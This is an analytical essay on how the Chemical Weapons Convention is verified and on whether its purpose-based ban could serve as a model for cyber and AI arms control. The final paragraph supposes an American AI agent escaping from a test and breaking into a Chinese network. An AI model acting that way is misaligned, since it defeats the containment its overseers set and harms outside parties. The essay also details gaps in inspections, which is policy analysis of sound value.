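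The OPCW's laboratories have confirmed that tear gas was present at several places on the front. The OPCW (2024) reported in November that two laboratories, working separately, had found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade from a Ukrainian trench and in the soil beside it. In February the OPCW (2025) reported CS in more grenades and in soil and vegetation, all from three incidents in October 2024 near the villages of Mariivka and Illinka. A third report followed on 20 June 2025. According to Ukraine, laboratories found riot control agents in samples from all three of the OPCW's visits.

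These findings identified the chemical but not who had used it. The Moscow Times (2025) noted after the second report that the OPCW had blamed neither side. Russia's foreign ministry also attacked the evidence itself, complaining of "highly questionable evidence collection practices" (TASS, *OPCW technical secretariat involved in Kiev's chemical provocation against Russia*, 2024).

In November 2026 a Ukrainian investigation blamed the Russian military for a tear-gas attack in September 2024. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) describes it as the first investigation to make that link. The investigators' evidence included a video, posted on Telegram by a pro-Russian channel, of a grenade dropping tear gas onto Ukrainian soldiers. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports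 that Russia's envoy dismissed the post as a fabrication from a defunct channel. The OPCW said that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards.

Ukraine says it has recorded more than 14,000 such attacks since 2022, and that soldiers needed medical care after about 3,000 of them. The count comes from one side in a war, and the OPCW's laboratories have tested samples from only a tiny fraction of the incidents. But together, the laboratory results and the video are strong evidence that Russian troops used tear gas in at least one attack. On 25 November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked for OPCW procedures to be used to identify those responsible.

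Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. In July 2026 it gave the OPCW what it called evidence of smoke grenades containing chloropicrin at Ukrainian positions in the Donetsk region, according to the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026). In 2024 the United States had accused Russia of using the same chemical. Chloropicrin irritates the eyes and lungs, as tear gas does, but neither army could defend it as a riot control agent, because it is on Schedule 3 and the treaty's definition of a riot control agent excludes every scheduled chemical.

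Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of using gas on the battlefield, which both treat as a violation of the convention. As in Syria, the rule is clear enough, and the governments disagree about what happened.

### Is the law-enforcement exception too vague?

Critics argue that the law enforcement exception invites abuse. The Convention does not define law enforcement, so a government can develop a chemical that knocks people out, buy equipment to spread it and train units to use it, and justify all of it as policing. If war came, the government would have most of what it needed for a chemical attack.

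The available equipment partly supports this argument. Shang and colleagues describe drones, large-calibre shells and launchers that fire several projectiles at once, all of which can spread riot control agents over wide areas or long distances. Manufacturers develop these systems for police, at least nominally, but armies could adopt them. The OPCW's scientific advisers warned in 2018 that some of them could carry more dangerous chemicals. Even with ordinary tear gas, policing and armed conflict can be hard to separate. In spring 2018, for example, Israeli security forces used drones to drop tear gas on Palestinian protesters along the border with Gaza.

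Defenders of the law-enforcement exception reply that many states would probably not have joined the Convention without it. Police all over the world use tear gas to break up crowds and make arrests, and a treaty without the exception would have forced governments to give it up or stay out. The world might then have lost its ban on nerve agents over a rule about police use of tear gas.

This reply justifies an exception for tear gas better than it justifies the open wording. The Convention already defines riot control agents, and the drafters could have limited police to those. That would have allowed riot police to use tear gas and ruled out the aerosol used in the Moscow theatre. Some governments may have wanted more freedom and would have refused the narrower text, so the open wording may have been the best the drafters could get.

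Negotiators of a purpose-based ban on AI hacking would face a similar demand for an exception, because police and intelligence services break into computers too. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention restricted one way of using one class of chemicals in a divided vote, 19 years after the use of such chemicals killed 125 people. That history is a reason to settle the limits of any exception before governments sign.

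## How is compliance with the chemical weapons ban checked?

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention tell the OPCW which chemicals their industries handle, and OPCW inspectors visit some of the plants to check these declarations. The rules are in the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), usually called the Verification Annex, which is more than twice as long as the treaty's articles. Thakur and Haru (2006), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, describe the treaty's monitoring of private companies as deeper and broader than anything governments had considered before or have copied since.

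Inspectors check far less than the treaty bans. Routine inspections cover only the chemicals on the treaty's three schedules and the larger plants that make other organic chemicals.

### Declarations and thresholds

How closely the OPCW monitors a plant depends on which chemicals it handles and in what amounts. The thresholds below are yearly amounts. They apply to production, processing and consumption of Schedule 2 chemicals, but only to production of Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals. The notice periods and time limits come from the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for companies that expect an inspection.

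| Chemicals | Declare above | Inspect above | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin | Any production, except small laboratory amounts | Any declared facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| BZ, an incapacitating agent on Schedule 2 | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Other toxic chemicals on Schedule 2 | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Precursors on Schedule 2 | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
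| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

According to NACWC's *Thresholds*, a plant generally has to handle ten times the declaration threshold before it is open to inspection. The OPCW therefore knows about many plants that its inspectors have no routine right to enter.

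The rules for Schedule 1 chemicals are much stricter than those for the rest. Under the Verification Annex, a country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. It must make most of what it needs at a single small facility, with no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres. The vessel limit is practical because an inspector can measure a vessel in minutes, and a plant built on that scale would take a long time to supply an army. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine don't have to declare it.

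At the other end are plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, which include nearly all carbon compounds. A site goes on the list if it made more than 200 tonnes of these chemicals in the previous year, or if one of its plants made more than 30 tonnes of a single organic chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur, so a plant equipped to handle these elements might be easier to convert to making weapons. The Verification Annex exempts sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons.

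### One plant, from declaration to inspection

Suppose a company plans to make 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and sell it to ink manufacturers. Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas and is listed on Schedule 2. Forty tonnes is well above the thresholds for declaration (1 tonne) and inspection (10 tonnes).

The company sends its plans to its country's National Authority, which must pass them to the OPCW at least 60 days before the year begins. The declaration gives the plant's owner, address, building and capacity, and the amount the company expects to make. Within 90 days of the end of the year, the National Authority sends a second declaration with the actual figures. If the company decides during the year to make an unplanned batch, the OPCW must hear about it at least five days before work starts.

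The declaration must also state what the thiodiglycol is for, including, if the company knows, the kinds of product buyers will make from it. Inspectors can then compare the stated purpose with the amount, as the types-and-quantities test requires.

OPCW inspectors must make their first visit within a year of the first declaration of production. They assess how dangerous the site could be, looking at how much thiodiglycol it usually stores and how easily someone could convert the plant to make or bottle something more toxic. The OPCW and the government then have 90 days to reach an agreement on how later inspections will work, unless both think they don't need one.

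The OPCW chooses the dates of later visits so that the company can't predict them, and it can visit at most twice in a calendar year. In practice it visits much less often. British sites that handle Schedule 2 chemicals have been inspected every three to four years on average.

The company gets at least 48 hours' notice of the next inspection. A team of two to four inspectors lands at an agreed airport. If the plant is in Britain, British officials check the team's equipment there against an approved list. Managers at the plant brief the inspectors for up to three hours, then the inspectors walk round the site with an escort. They usually ask to see control rooms, warehouses, waste treatment, disused buildings, the first-aid room and the fire station. The UK government's advice to companies mentions air filters, detectors, special safety features and the medicines kept on site. For example,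 a plant that makes ink solvent would need to explain a large stock of nerve agent antidotes.

The inspectors then go through the records for the previous three years and work out a mass balance, which compares the amount of a chemical the plant received or made with the amount that left or was used. Say the plant began the year with 3 tonnes of thiodiglycol, made 40, sold 36 and lost 1 as waste. It should have 6 tonnes left. If the tanks hold only 4, the company has to explain what happened to the other 2.

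A dishonest company could invent a sale to cover the missing 2 tonnes, but it would then need a matching invoice and delivery note. If it hid the production instead, its purchases of raw materials would look too high. Inspectors can ask for all of these records, along with stock counts and maintenance logs. Forging three years of documents that agree with one another and with what is in the tanks is much harder than forging a single document.

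The plant's customers are harder to track. The treaty also requires a declaration for an ink manufacturer that uses more than a tonne of thiodiglycol a year, but not for one that uses 900 kilograms. Several small buyers working together could collect a worrying amount without any of them crossing the threshold. The treaty leaves that problem to national law and the police.

Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors write up their preliminary findings and show a draft to the company and the National Authority. Minor mistakes, such as an outdated company name, are common. The inspectors record an "issue requiring further attention" for something more serious, such as an undeclared plant or a badly wrong production figure. The worst result is an "uncertainty", meaning they couldn't complete the mass balance or get enough access to rule out production of Schedule 1 chemicals. According to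 the UK government, uncertainties are very rare. A British company that causes one by failing to keep proper records can face prosecution.

The OPCW announced that it had completed its 3,000th inspection of the chemical industry in August 2015 (Diplomat Magazine, 2015). That is about 165 a year since the treaty took effect, not counting visits to weapons stores or destruction plants. These inspections are useful for confirming that honest companies are telling the truth. In *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, the OPCW describes them as cooperative events in which inspectors check the contents of declarations and do not take "an investigative approach".

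### Samples and trade secrets

Inspectors can also take samples, which can reveal chemicals missing from a plant's records. They do this only occasionally, mostly at Schedule 2 plants. Plant staff normally fill the sample bottles while the inspectors watch, and the government may keep part of each sample in case of a dispute. The inspectors analyse the samples on site if they can, with equipment they bring.

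If a sample has to leave the site, at least two laboratories designated by the OPCW must analyse it. The OPCW's director-general certifies these laboratories and oversees their quality control. Using two reduces the risk that one contaminated instrument will lead to an accusation against a government, and makes a positive result harder to dismiss.

Companies worry about a different risk, that an inspector will learn how they make a profitable product. The treaty deals with this through managed access, which lets inspectors answer their question without seeing everything else. A company can cover equipment unrelated to the inspection, log off computers, remove papers from an office or let only one inspector into a sensitive room. It can also let inspectors choose which rooms to see. If there are twenty similar storerooms, they might pick three at random, so the company couldn't know in advance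 where to hide anything.

The company still has to show it is complying. The UK government advises companies to use managed access sparingly, because covering everything looks suspicious and will lead to more questions. At the end of a visit, British officials make sure the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and aren't taking any documents without the company's consent.

Managed access works partly because inspectors ask narrow questions. For example, they can find out whether a vessel contains sarin without learning trade secrets such as the temperature at which the company makes a solvent.

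### Destroying the declared stockpiles

Countries that already had chemical weapons faced much closer inspection than the chemical industry. Within 30 days of joining, each had to give the OPCW a detailed inventory of its weapons and their precise locations. Inspectors counted the munitions, identified the chemicals and put seals on the stores so that they could tell if anyone removed anything.

The country then had to destroy everything while inspectors monitored the process in person and with instruments. It could choose the method, but the Verification Annex bans burying the weapons, dumping them in water or burning them in open pits. The process must make it practically impossible to turn the chemicals back into weapons. For the most dangerous category, the annex set targets of destroying 1 percent after three years, 20 percent after five, 45 percent after seven and everything after ten.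 The early targets gave each country some evidence that the others were disarming too before it gave up most of its own weapons.

Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical warfare agents, according to NACWC, and inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. The last item was an American M55 rocket filled with sarin, which a plant in Kentucky destroyed on 7 July 2023. Chemistry World reported that the OPCW had confirmed that no declared stockpile remained.

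The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons eleven years after the latest date the treaty allowed. The original ten-year deadline expired in 2007, and the longest permitted extension ended in 2012. But members could see how much remained and watch the amount fall, which made the delay easier to tolerate than if the work had been done in secret.

Inspectors can count only the weapons a government has declared. Syria gave the OPCW an inventory after joining the convention in 2013, and for more than a decade the organisation could not confirm that it was complete. Its inspectors could watch Syria destroy the weapons it had listed, but they could not tell how much it had kept.

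### Challenge inspections

Under the treaty, any member that doubts another's compliance can request a challenge inspection of any site in the other's territory, declared or not. According to *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it, and the accused government has no right to refuse.

If one government suspects that another is filling shells with mustard gas at an army depot, it can send the OPCW the depot's coordinates and explain its suspicion. The convention's verification annex requires the OPCW to tell the accused government the location at least 12 hours before inspectors arrive in the country. No inspector may come from either country.

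The two sides may then argue about where the site's boundary lies. The accused government has to bring the inspectors to the site within 36 hours of their arrival, even if the boundary is still in dispute, and must let them inside within 108 hours. It can use managed access to protect military secrets, but if it keeps the inspectors out of a building, it has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in some other way. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the government agrees.

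With the minimum notice, the government could have five days to remove evidence between learning the location and letting inspectors in. To make that harder, the government must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, and the inspectors take over when they reach the site. They can inspect departing trucks and take samples of air, soil and waste water just outside the boundary. Moving hundreds of shells unnoticed on the first day would be difficult, and removing every trace of their contents would be even harder.

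The inspectors may not search people who leave on foot or in their own cars. This gap matters little when the evidence is a stack of artillery shells, but it would matter a lot if the evidence fitted on a memory stick.

According to the UK government's guide, in an edition revised in 2023 or later, no member had yet requested or received a challenge inspection, although Britain and others have held practice ones with the OPCW. This means Britain did not request one in Russia after the Salisbury poisoning, and nobody requested one in Syria.

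The reasons probably have more to do with politics than with the rules. A request is a public accusation, and the government making it has to name a place. If the inspectors find nothing, because the intelligence was wrong or the weapons were already gone, the accused government will claim that the inspection proved its innocence. It may also ask for an inspection in return. Governments that fear this can instead send written questions or publish their evidence, as Britain did with Russia.

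Supporters can argue that the procedure deters cheating even if no one uses it, but that depends on governments believing that someone would. No government can be sure that a secret site will stay off limits, and a weapons plant is harder to hide when an inspection could come next week. But no one has requested an inspection under the procedure in almost thirty years, despite several serious accusations, so a government planning to cheat has good reason to discount the risk.

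### What inspectors don't look for

Many chemicals, including chlorine, fall outside routine inspection. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's schedules, and because it contains no carbon, it is also outside the broad category for unscheduled organic chemicals. The treaty doesn't require a government to declare a factory's chlorine production to the OPCW, even if the factory makes 100,000 tonnes a year. If the government put some of that chlorine in bombs, inspectors would not check for the missing cylinders during routine inspections.

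Tear gas gets only a little more scrutiny. Each member has to tell the OPCW which chemicals it holds for riot control, but not how much of each. The OPCW can therefore check whether a gas is a suitable type for police work, but it has no declared figure for judging whether the quantity is suitable.

Inspectors also have a narrow task at the plants they do visit. At a site that makes unscheduled organic chemicals, they aim in particular to confirm that it isn't making anything on Schedule 1, and they may take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals. These checks could miss a new poison that isn't on any schedule. Even in a challenge inspection, the accused government may try to limit the analysis of samples to scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. Before members added the Novichok agents to the schedules in 2020, a laboratory under that restriction could have tested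 a sample containing one and correctly reported that it had found no scheduled chemicals.

Inspectors rarely visit most plants. For Schedule 3 sites and unscheduled organic chemical sites together, the Verification Annex limits each country to three inspections a year plus 5 percent of the number of sites it has declared, with a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites can have at most eight inspections a year. A country with 1,000 would have 53 without the maximum, but is limited to 20. If all of its sites were large enough to inspect, each would get a visit about once every fifty years.

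In 2000, Julian Perry Robinson warned, in a passage Pearson quotes, that the OPCW's staff were "sighted only towards" the listed chemicals. This was slightly overstated, because inspectors also visit plants that make unlisted chemicals. But he was right about their focus, since they visit those plants to look for listed chemicals and leave the National Authorities to check for the rest.

A National Authority can do things that the OPCW can't, such as license companies that sell chlorine, require them to report thefts, ask why a customer with no obvious need has ordered ten cylinders, and send the police. This works reasonably well against criminals and terrorists, but not when the government itself is breaking the treaty, because the National Authority belongs to that government.

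In 2003 the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board found that the number of dangerous unscheduled chemicals had grown significantly. It still accepted that inspections would cover less than the ban does, in order to keep verification "acceptable, feasible, and affordable."

Each of those words describes a real limit. Companies would not have accepted inspectors who could examine any product they liked. Inspectors could not have visited every waterworks, swimming pool and farm that keeps poisonous chemicals, and trying would have left less money for monitoring the destruction of nerve agents. The board's judgement made sense when the treaty's most urgent problem was tens of thousands of tonnes of existing weapons. It is less reassuring now that those weapons are gone and the recent cases have involved chlorine, tear gas and small amounts of unlisted poison. After a chemical attack, the OPCW can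 investigate under separate rules, whatever chemical was used.

### AI and automated laboratories

Inspectors and intelligence agencies have usually been able to look for signs of weapons work, such as experienced chemists and specialised equipment. In March 2026 a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board warned that some of these signs may become less reliable. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers laboratories where machines do much of the practical work. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiment. A self-driving laboratory also uses AI to choose each experiment based on the results of the last.

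Automated laboratories reduce the need for skills that chemists used to learn at the bench, and they let people work remotely. The working group thought this could change the traditional indicators of weapons-related activity. People who wanted to develop a new poison might not need to recruit an experienced chemist or build their own laboratory. For now, most of these laboratories are in advanced research settings, but companies are selling more of the equipment and it is getting easier to use. The working group recommended that the OPCW follow the field closely, test realistic cases and develop indicators of misuse that it can share with members.

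The effect will probably be larger for small amounts than for arsenals. A robot can do a chemist's manual work, but a country that wants a hundred tonnes of mustard gas still needs hundreds of drums of raw material, large vessels and somewhere to put the waste. Inspectors can find those things whether people or machines run the plant. Making a few grams for an assassination, already the hardest case for inspectors, leaves much less to find.

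AI could also help the OPCW process declarations. The working group suggested using it to digitise old and new ones, extract the figures and make them searchable. Software could then flag a plant whose figures had changed oddly from one year to the next, or a shipment that the exporting country declared but the importing country didn't, leaving the decisions to staff. The group also saw uses for AI in studying satellite images before a visit and in identifying chemicals from complicated laboratory data, provided that someone independent had checked how well the tools performed.

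Most of these improvements would help inspectors with sites and chemicals that governments have already declared, but the automated laboratories would make undeclared work harder to notice. Unless the OPCW and its members also get better at finding such work, AI could widen the gap between what the treaty bans and what anyone checks.

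## Who has proposed a cyber agreement on the chemical model?

For more than fifteen years, diplomats and academics have suggested that a cyber treaty could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most wanted to copy its worldwide membership, its help for members under attack, or the stigma it attaches to chemical weapons. Few looked closely at the general-purpose criterion, although it is the part of the treaty that deals with dual use.

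### Geers's five principles

Kenneth Geers, then the American representative at NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, made the most direct comparison. His article *Cyber Weapons Convention* (2010) presented the chemical treaty as a useful model for containing conflict on the internet. In *Strategic Cyber Security* (2011), he identified five principles behind the treaty's success and asked whether each would work in cyberspace. He thought political will, universal membership and assistance would, but prohibition and inspection would not.

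Political will could come from a shared fear of cyberattacks, if at least the United States, Russia, China and the European Union took part. Universal membership would suit the internet because attackers route their traffic through countries that don't cooperate with the victim's police, and they could use any country outside the treaty this way.

Geers imagined an international body like the OPCW that would assist its members by training their security staff and advising them on law and policy. It would also keep a crisis team ready to travel anywhere and publish what it found. Such a team might be the best reason to join for a small country whose hospitals had just gone offline.

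He also wanted the treaty's staff to monitor internet traffic worldwide in real time, without seeing anyone's personal data. That goes far beyond assistance. The OPCW gives a factory at least a day's notice before it visits, and governments that insist on such limits are unlikely to let foreigners monitor their networks continuously.

Geers argues against prohibition on the grounds that malicious code is hard to define. In May 2009, the security company Kaspersky found 42,520 different malicious, advertising or otherwise unwanted programs on its customers' computers. Any programmer can write more, and people who can't program can download attack tools. An intruder who steals an administrator's password may not need malicious code, because the network's own remote-access tools are enough to do the damage.

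He was no more hopeful about inspection. OPCW inspectors could visit about 5,000 industrial sites, which he called a manageable number, but a single memory stick could already hold two trillion bits of data. He thought these two problems might be serious enough for governments to drop the word "weapons" and call the treaty an Internet Security Convention.

Geers's objection to prohibition is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that a treaty would have to specify which programs it bans, and the chemical treaty doesn't ban chemicals that way. He mentions the purpose rule in one sentence of his summary of the treaty but never tests it. The rule works quite well for his own example. An intruder who uses a stolen password to wreck a hospital's network has a hostile purpose, even though the tools are legitimate. But the rule can't identify the intruder, and Geers was right that any ban would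 need much better attribution, meaning ways to establish who carried out an attack and who is responsible for it.

Geers compared four strategies for reducing cyberattacks, including deterrence and an arms control treaty, and judged IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses, the most promising. He expected it to make attackers less anonymous, and it depended less than a treaty on other governments' choices.

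### A ban on use alone

The Cambridge political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni proposed a convention that would restrict the use of cyber weapons but not their possession in *Why the World Needs an International Cyberwar Convention* (2017). She argued that governments could hardly agree on what counts as a cyber weapon before someone uses it, because so much of the technology is dual-use. Under her convention, members could promise, for example, never to use cyber weapons first or never to use them against certain targets.

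She defines cyber warfare as a state's deliberate and hostile use of a cyber weapon to injure or kill people, or to cause significant damage or disruption to another state's strategic assets or critical infrastructure. This excludes surveillance and intrusions for purely economic gain. The definition covers Stuxnet, the malicious program that attacked the centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. It probably doesn't cover the 2025 campaign in which a suspected Chinese state group used Claude to break into companies and government agencies, because the group seems to have been collecting intelligence.

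Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's convention is a use-only ban. It forbids hostile use but does not limit development or possession, so it covers less than the chemical treaty does. Suppose a government builds an AI agent to shut down a neighbour's power grid and trains a unit to run it. The government would not breach the convention until it attacked. But it would already be in breach of a rule copied from the general-purpose criterion, just as a government that keeps chlorine for a planned attack is in breach of the chemical treaty.

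Her convention therefore resembles the Geneva Protocol of 1925 more than the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Her convention may be the right place to start, because if Zanders is right that a ban on hostile purposes can't work until hostile use is illegal, governments would need something like it before they could agree on anything stricter.

A use-only ban is also easier to check, she argues, because nobody has to search for hidden weapons. During the Cold War the superpowers had to count each other's missiles in advance, since a single nuclear strike could do irreparable damage. A cyberattack is less destructive, and the victim can usually wait to retaliate, so finding out afterwards who was responsible matters more. She would have a joint international body do this. Its members would also decide together on an appropriate punishment, so that a government couldn't use a vague accusation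 as an excuse for sanctions or air strikes.

This argument works best for attacks that everyone notices, such as a blackout, and less well for an intruder who hides in a power company's network for two years and could either spy on it or shut it down. In *A Cyber Warfare Convention?*, a sceptical paper for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Brown and Friedman point out that cyber weapons often go undetected for years after their release, whereas a large chemical attack is hard to miss.

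Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also expects a ban on conduct such as attacking civilians to stay relevant longer than a list of forbidden software, which would soon be out of date. She cites the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, which banned poison and asphyxiating gas and which she thinks have largely held up over time.

The wording of the Hague agreements has lasted, but early compliance was terrible. Brown and Friedman call the agreements "worthless" in the First World War, when gas killed more than 100,000 soldiers and injured over a million. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni wrote in 2017 that the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules and inspections had so far deterred major violations. That assessment was generous, since chlorine attacks in Syria had begun three years earlier.

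She borrows more directly from the chemical treaty when she explains why governments would join. The OPCW helps its members protect themselves against chemical attack by supplying detectors, alarm systems and protective equipment, and the treaty provides for a voluntary assistance fund. A cyber convention could similarly offer training and technical help. It could also oblige members to assist a country under severe attack, and a common fund could help pay to rebuild that country's damaged infrastructure.

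Assistance is probably the easiest part of the chemical model to copy, because it doesn't require members to trust one another about secret programmes. A country that receives help to fix its hospital networks is safer even if its neighbours are cheating. But assistance alone would not limit what anyone may do, so it couldn't replace a ban.

### Are cyber weapons too useful to give up?

Brown and Friedman doubt that verification is the main obstacle to a treaty. Most countries joined the Biological Weapons Convention even though it has no inspectors, and no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. They think governments gave up chemical and biological weapons mostly because the weapons weren't very useful. Such weapons are expensive to store safely, depend on the weather, and can drift back towards the people who released them.

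Cyber weapons don't have most of these drawbacks. Armies can use them to blind an air defence system before a raid, and intelligence services rely on similar intrusions every day in peacetime. Cyber weapons may spread further than their makers intended, but a government can protect itself by privately telling its own defenders which flaws to fix, whereas no comparable fix exists for nerve gas.

Brown and Friedman also doubt that a taboo would develop. Governments first banned poison gas partly because of the suffering it caused, but most cyberattacks cause no deaths that television could show. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the chemical precedent. She thinks governments need a strong norm against using both kinds of weapon all the more because they are cheap and easy to hide.

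An attack on hospitals or on a power grid in winter could produce such a norm because its victims would be visible, but a treaty might not follow. Public horror after the First World War helped lead to the Geneva Protocol, but a treaty that also banned possession took almost seventy more years.

The argument that cyber weapons are too useful to give up is strong against a treaty that would make armies abandon them. It is weaker against a ban on attacking particular targets, because a government could keep its weapons and lose little by leaving those targets alone. Brown and Friedman quote a prediction by Richard Clarke, who advised three American presidents on security, that most countries would promise not to attack one another's financial networks. An attack on one large bank might bring down the whole international financial system, including the attacker's own banks.

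Power grids are a harder case because they supply air bases as well as hospitals, and a general might see a military reason to attack one. Governments would have to decide whether a permitted military purpose could ever justify cutting off civilians' electricity, and Clarke's banking example doesn't help with that.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans unlisted poisons as well as listed ones, as the Salisbury case showed. Brown and Friedman mistakenly describe it as having a clear list of banned substances and say that it doesn't cover some highly toxic materials developed by the Soviet Union. This matters for the comparison because a treaty that worked as they say would be a poor model for cyber, where new tools appear every day. The convention's actual definition is much better suited to covering new chemicals.

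The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, published in January 2018, gives four reasons to doubt such agreements: governments can't easily measure one another's cyber strength, they are unsure what effects the technology will have, they would struggle to monitor an agreement, and they would struggle to enforce it. The first reason applies mainly to treaties that try to keep two arsenals in balance. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for every member, so a country doesn't need to know who is stronger before it joins. The monitoring and enforcement problems are harder to dismiss.

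*Steps towards Monitoring Cyberarms Compliance* disputes that inspection is hopeless, arguing that inspectors could often recover evidence that developers had deleted from their disks. It compares this evidence to the airlocks that inspectors in Iraq found in supposed food factories. But recovering a deleted exploit would not show whether someone had written it to attack a network or to test one. Brown and Friedman expect that an inspector walking through an offensive cyber centre could not tell it from a defensive one.

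### What experts said about the purpose test

For *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*, Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter (2023), a team connected with the Technical University of Darmstadt, reviewed the literature and interviewed experts. They used the same interviews for a second project comparing chemical and cyber arms control. They asked the experts what the main obstacles to a cyber agreement were and whether any made one impossible. They then asked whether three features of the chemical treaty could help: its lists of chemicals, its independent inspectors and its focus on purpose, the general-purpose criterion.

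The researchers sorted the answers by theme, such as dual use, attribution or political will, and published sample quotations for each theme without naming the speakers. The quotations show the range of opinion but not how many experts held each view.

Some proponents of a cyber agreement modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention favoured its general-purpose criterion. One said that a cyber agreement should copy the convention by regulating behaviour rather than technology. Another saw no other way to write prohibitions for cyberspace, but admitted that purpose is always difficult to establish. A third objected that the criterion is useless if nobody can find out who was behind an attack.

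These answers don't contradict each other, because the first two are mostly about how to write the rule and the third is about how to apply it. The interview question made the two tasks easy to confuse by introducing the criterion as one of the treaty's new methods of verification, along with lists and inspections. The criterion is a definition, and even a good one doesn't identify who broke the rule.

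The criterion also affects unused stockpiles, so calling it a rule about behaviour is incomplete. An agreement that regulated only what governments do with their cyber tools would be closer to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's convention.

A rule about use would ease only some of the obstacles that Reinhold and colleagues found. ESMT Berlin (2024), the business school where Pleil works, lists the main ones as rapid technical progress, a lack of political will, the absence of uniform definitions, and dual use. A rule about use reduces the problems of definition and dual use because governments don't have to sort software into weapons and ordinary tools. It may also last longer as the technology changes. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* likewise describes deciding what to control as a primary challenge for cyber agreements.

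A rule about use does much less to make governments willing to accept limits. One interviewee said that governments would not give up the advantages they get from cyber weapons in war, intelligence and corporate espionage. Another thought the most that could realistically be expected was for the countries with these capabilities to agree on which targets were acceptable. Even that modest agreement would protect hospitals if the countries agreed not to target them.

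Several interviewees also noted how small a cyber programme can be. One expert pointed out that a serious chemical weapons programme may need hundreds or thousands of tonnes of agent and a large infrastructure, while a cyber programme could be a single laptop. At the time of the interviews, the laptop still needed a skilled operator. AI agents that find and exploit flaws with little human help have reduced that need, which strengthens the contrast.

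### Proposals from AI governance

People who write about international AI agreements usually look to the Chemical Weapons Convention for its institutions. *Governing Dual-Use Technologies* (Wasil et al., 2024) compares the convention with agreements on nuclear technology, biological weapons and exports. It examines each agreement's purpose, powers and governance, and what happened when someone broke the rules. It draws lessons about verification, enforcement and keeping up with new technology, which could help governments design an AI agency but don't define hostile AI hacking.

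*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) considers military AI in general. It argues that arms control depends on how useful and how horrible governments think a weapon is, and on whether they can define a clear limit and check compliance with it. Brown and Friedman's pessimism about cyber weapons fits that test well, because these weapons have high military value and cause little public horror.

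No detailed proposal from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply the general-purpose criterion to AI cyber capability. The older cyber proposals were based on the assumption that people would plan and carry out most of an attack, and the AI proposals cover so many dangers that hacking gets little separate treatment. Nobody seems to have worked out in treaty language which purposes would be permitted for a model like Mythos Preview, or what the types-and-quantities test would measure.

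### What governments have agreed

Russia was an early supporter of a cyber treaty. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, it proposed at the United Nations in 2009 that states ban the use of cyber weapons in advance, and the United States rejected the idea. The Russian security official Vladislav Sherstyuk cited the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model. Just Security, an American law and policy site, argued that such a treaty could help reduce risks even if Russia's commitment was only for show.

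In 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN a draft code of conduct for "information security", and Russia drafted a separate convention. In *Non-proliferation Regime for Cyber Weapons*, a study supported by Microsoft, Barbieri, Darnis and Polito (2018) look to the chemical, biological and nuclear treaties for lessons. They report that the Russian draft defined information warfare to include mass psychological campaigns that aim to destabilise a society and its government, as well as damage to computer systems. The United States and many European countries saw this as an attempt to control free speech and rejected it.

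A purpose test would not settle that disagreement. If one government regards a critical news website as an attack and another regards it as journalism, they will also disagree about which purposes to permit. The chemical treaty's negotiators had an easier task because their treaty covered only one kind of harm, poisoning. Before governments could copy the chemical treaty's list of permitted purposes, they would first need to agree on which kind of harm a cyber treaty was meant to prevent.

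Governments have accepted much looser rules. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under one of them, a state should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. The UN's wider framework combines these norms with existing international law and measures to build confidence between governments. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni objects that the experts gave no clear guidance on when a cyber operation amounts to armed force, so a victim still can't be sure what response the law allows.

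In July 2025, UN members agreed to replace a temporary working group with a permanent forum for these discussions, called the Global Mechanism. Governments can negotiate there, but it has no inspectors and doesn't turn the norms into a treaty.

The United States and China took a separate step in September 2026, with a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Erica Lonergan, who co-wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article under the name Erica Borghard, regards both as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures reduce misunderstandings without limiting what either side may own or do. For example, if an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese network, American officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack.

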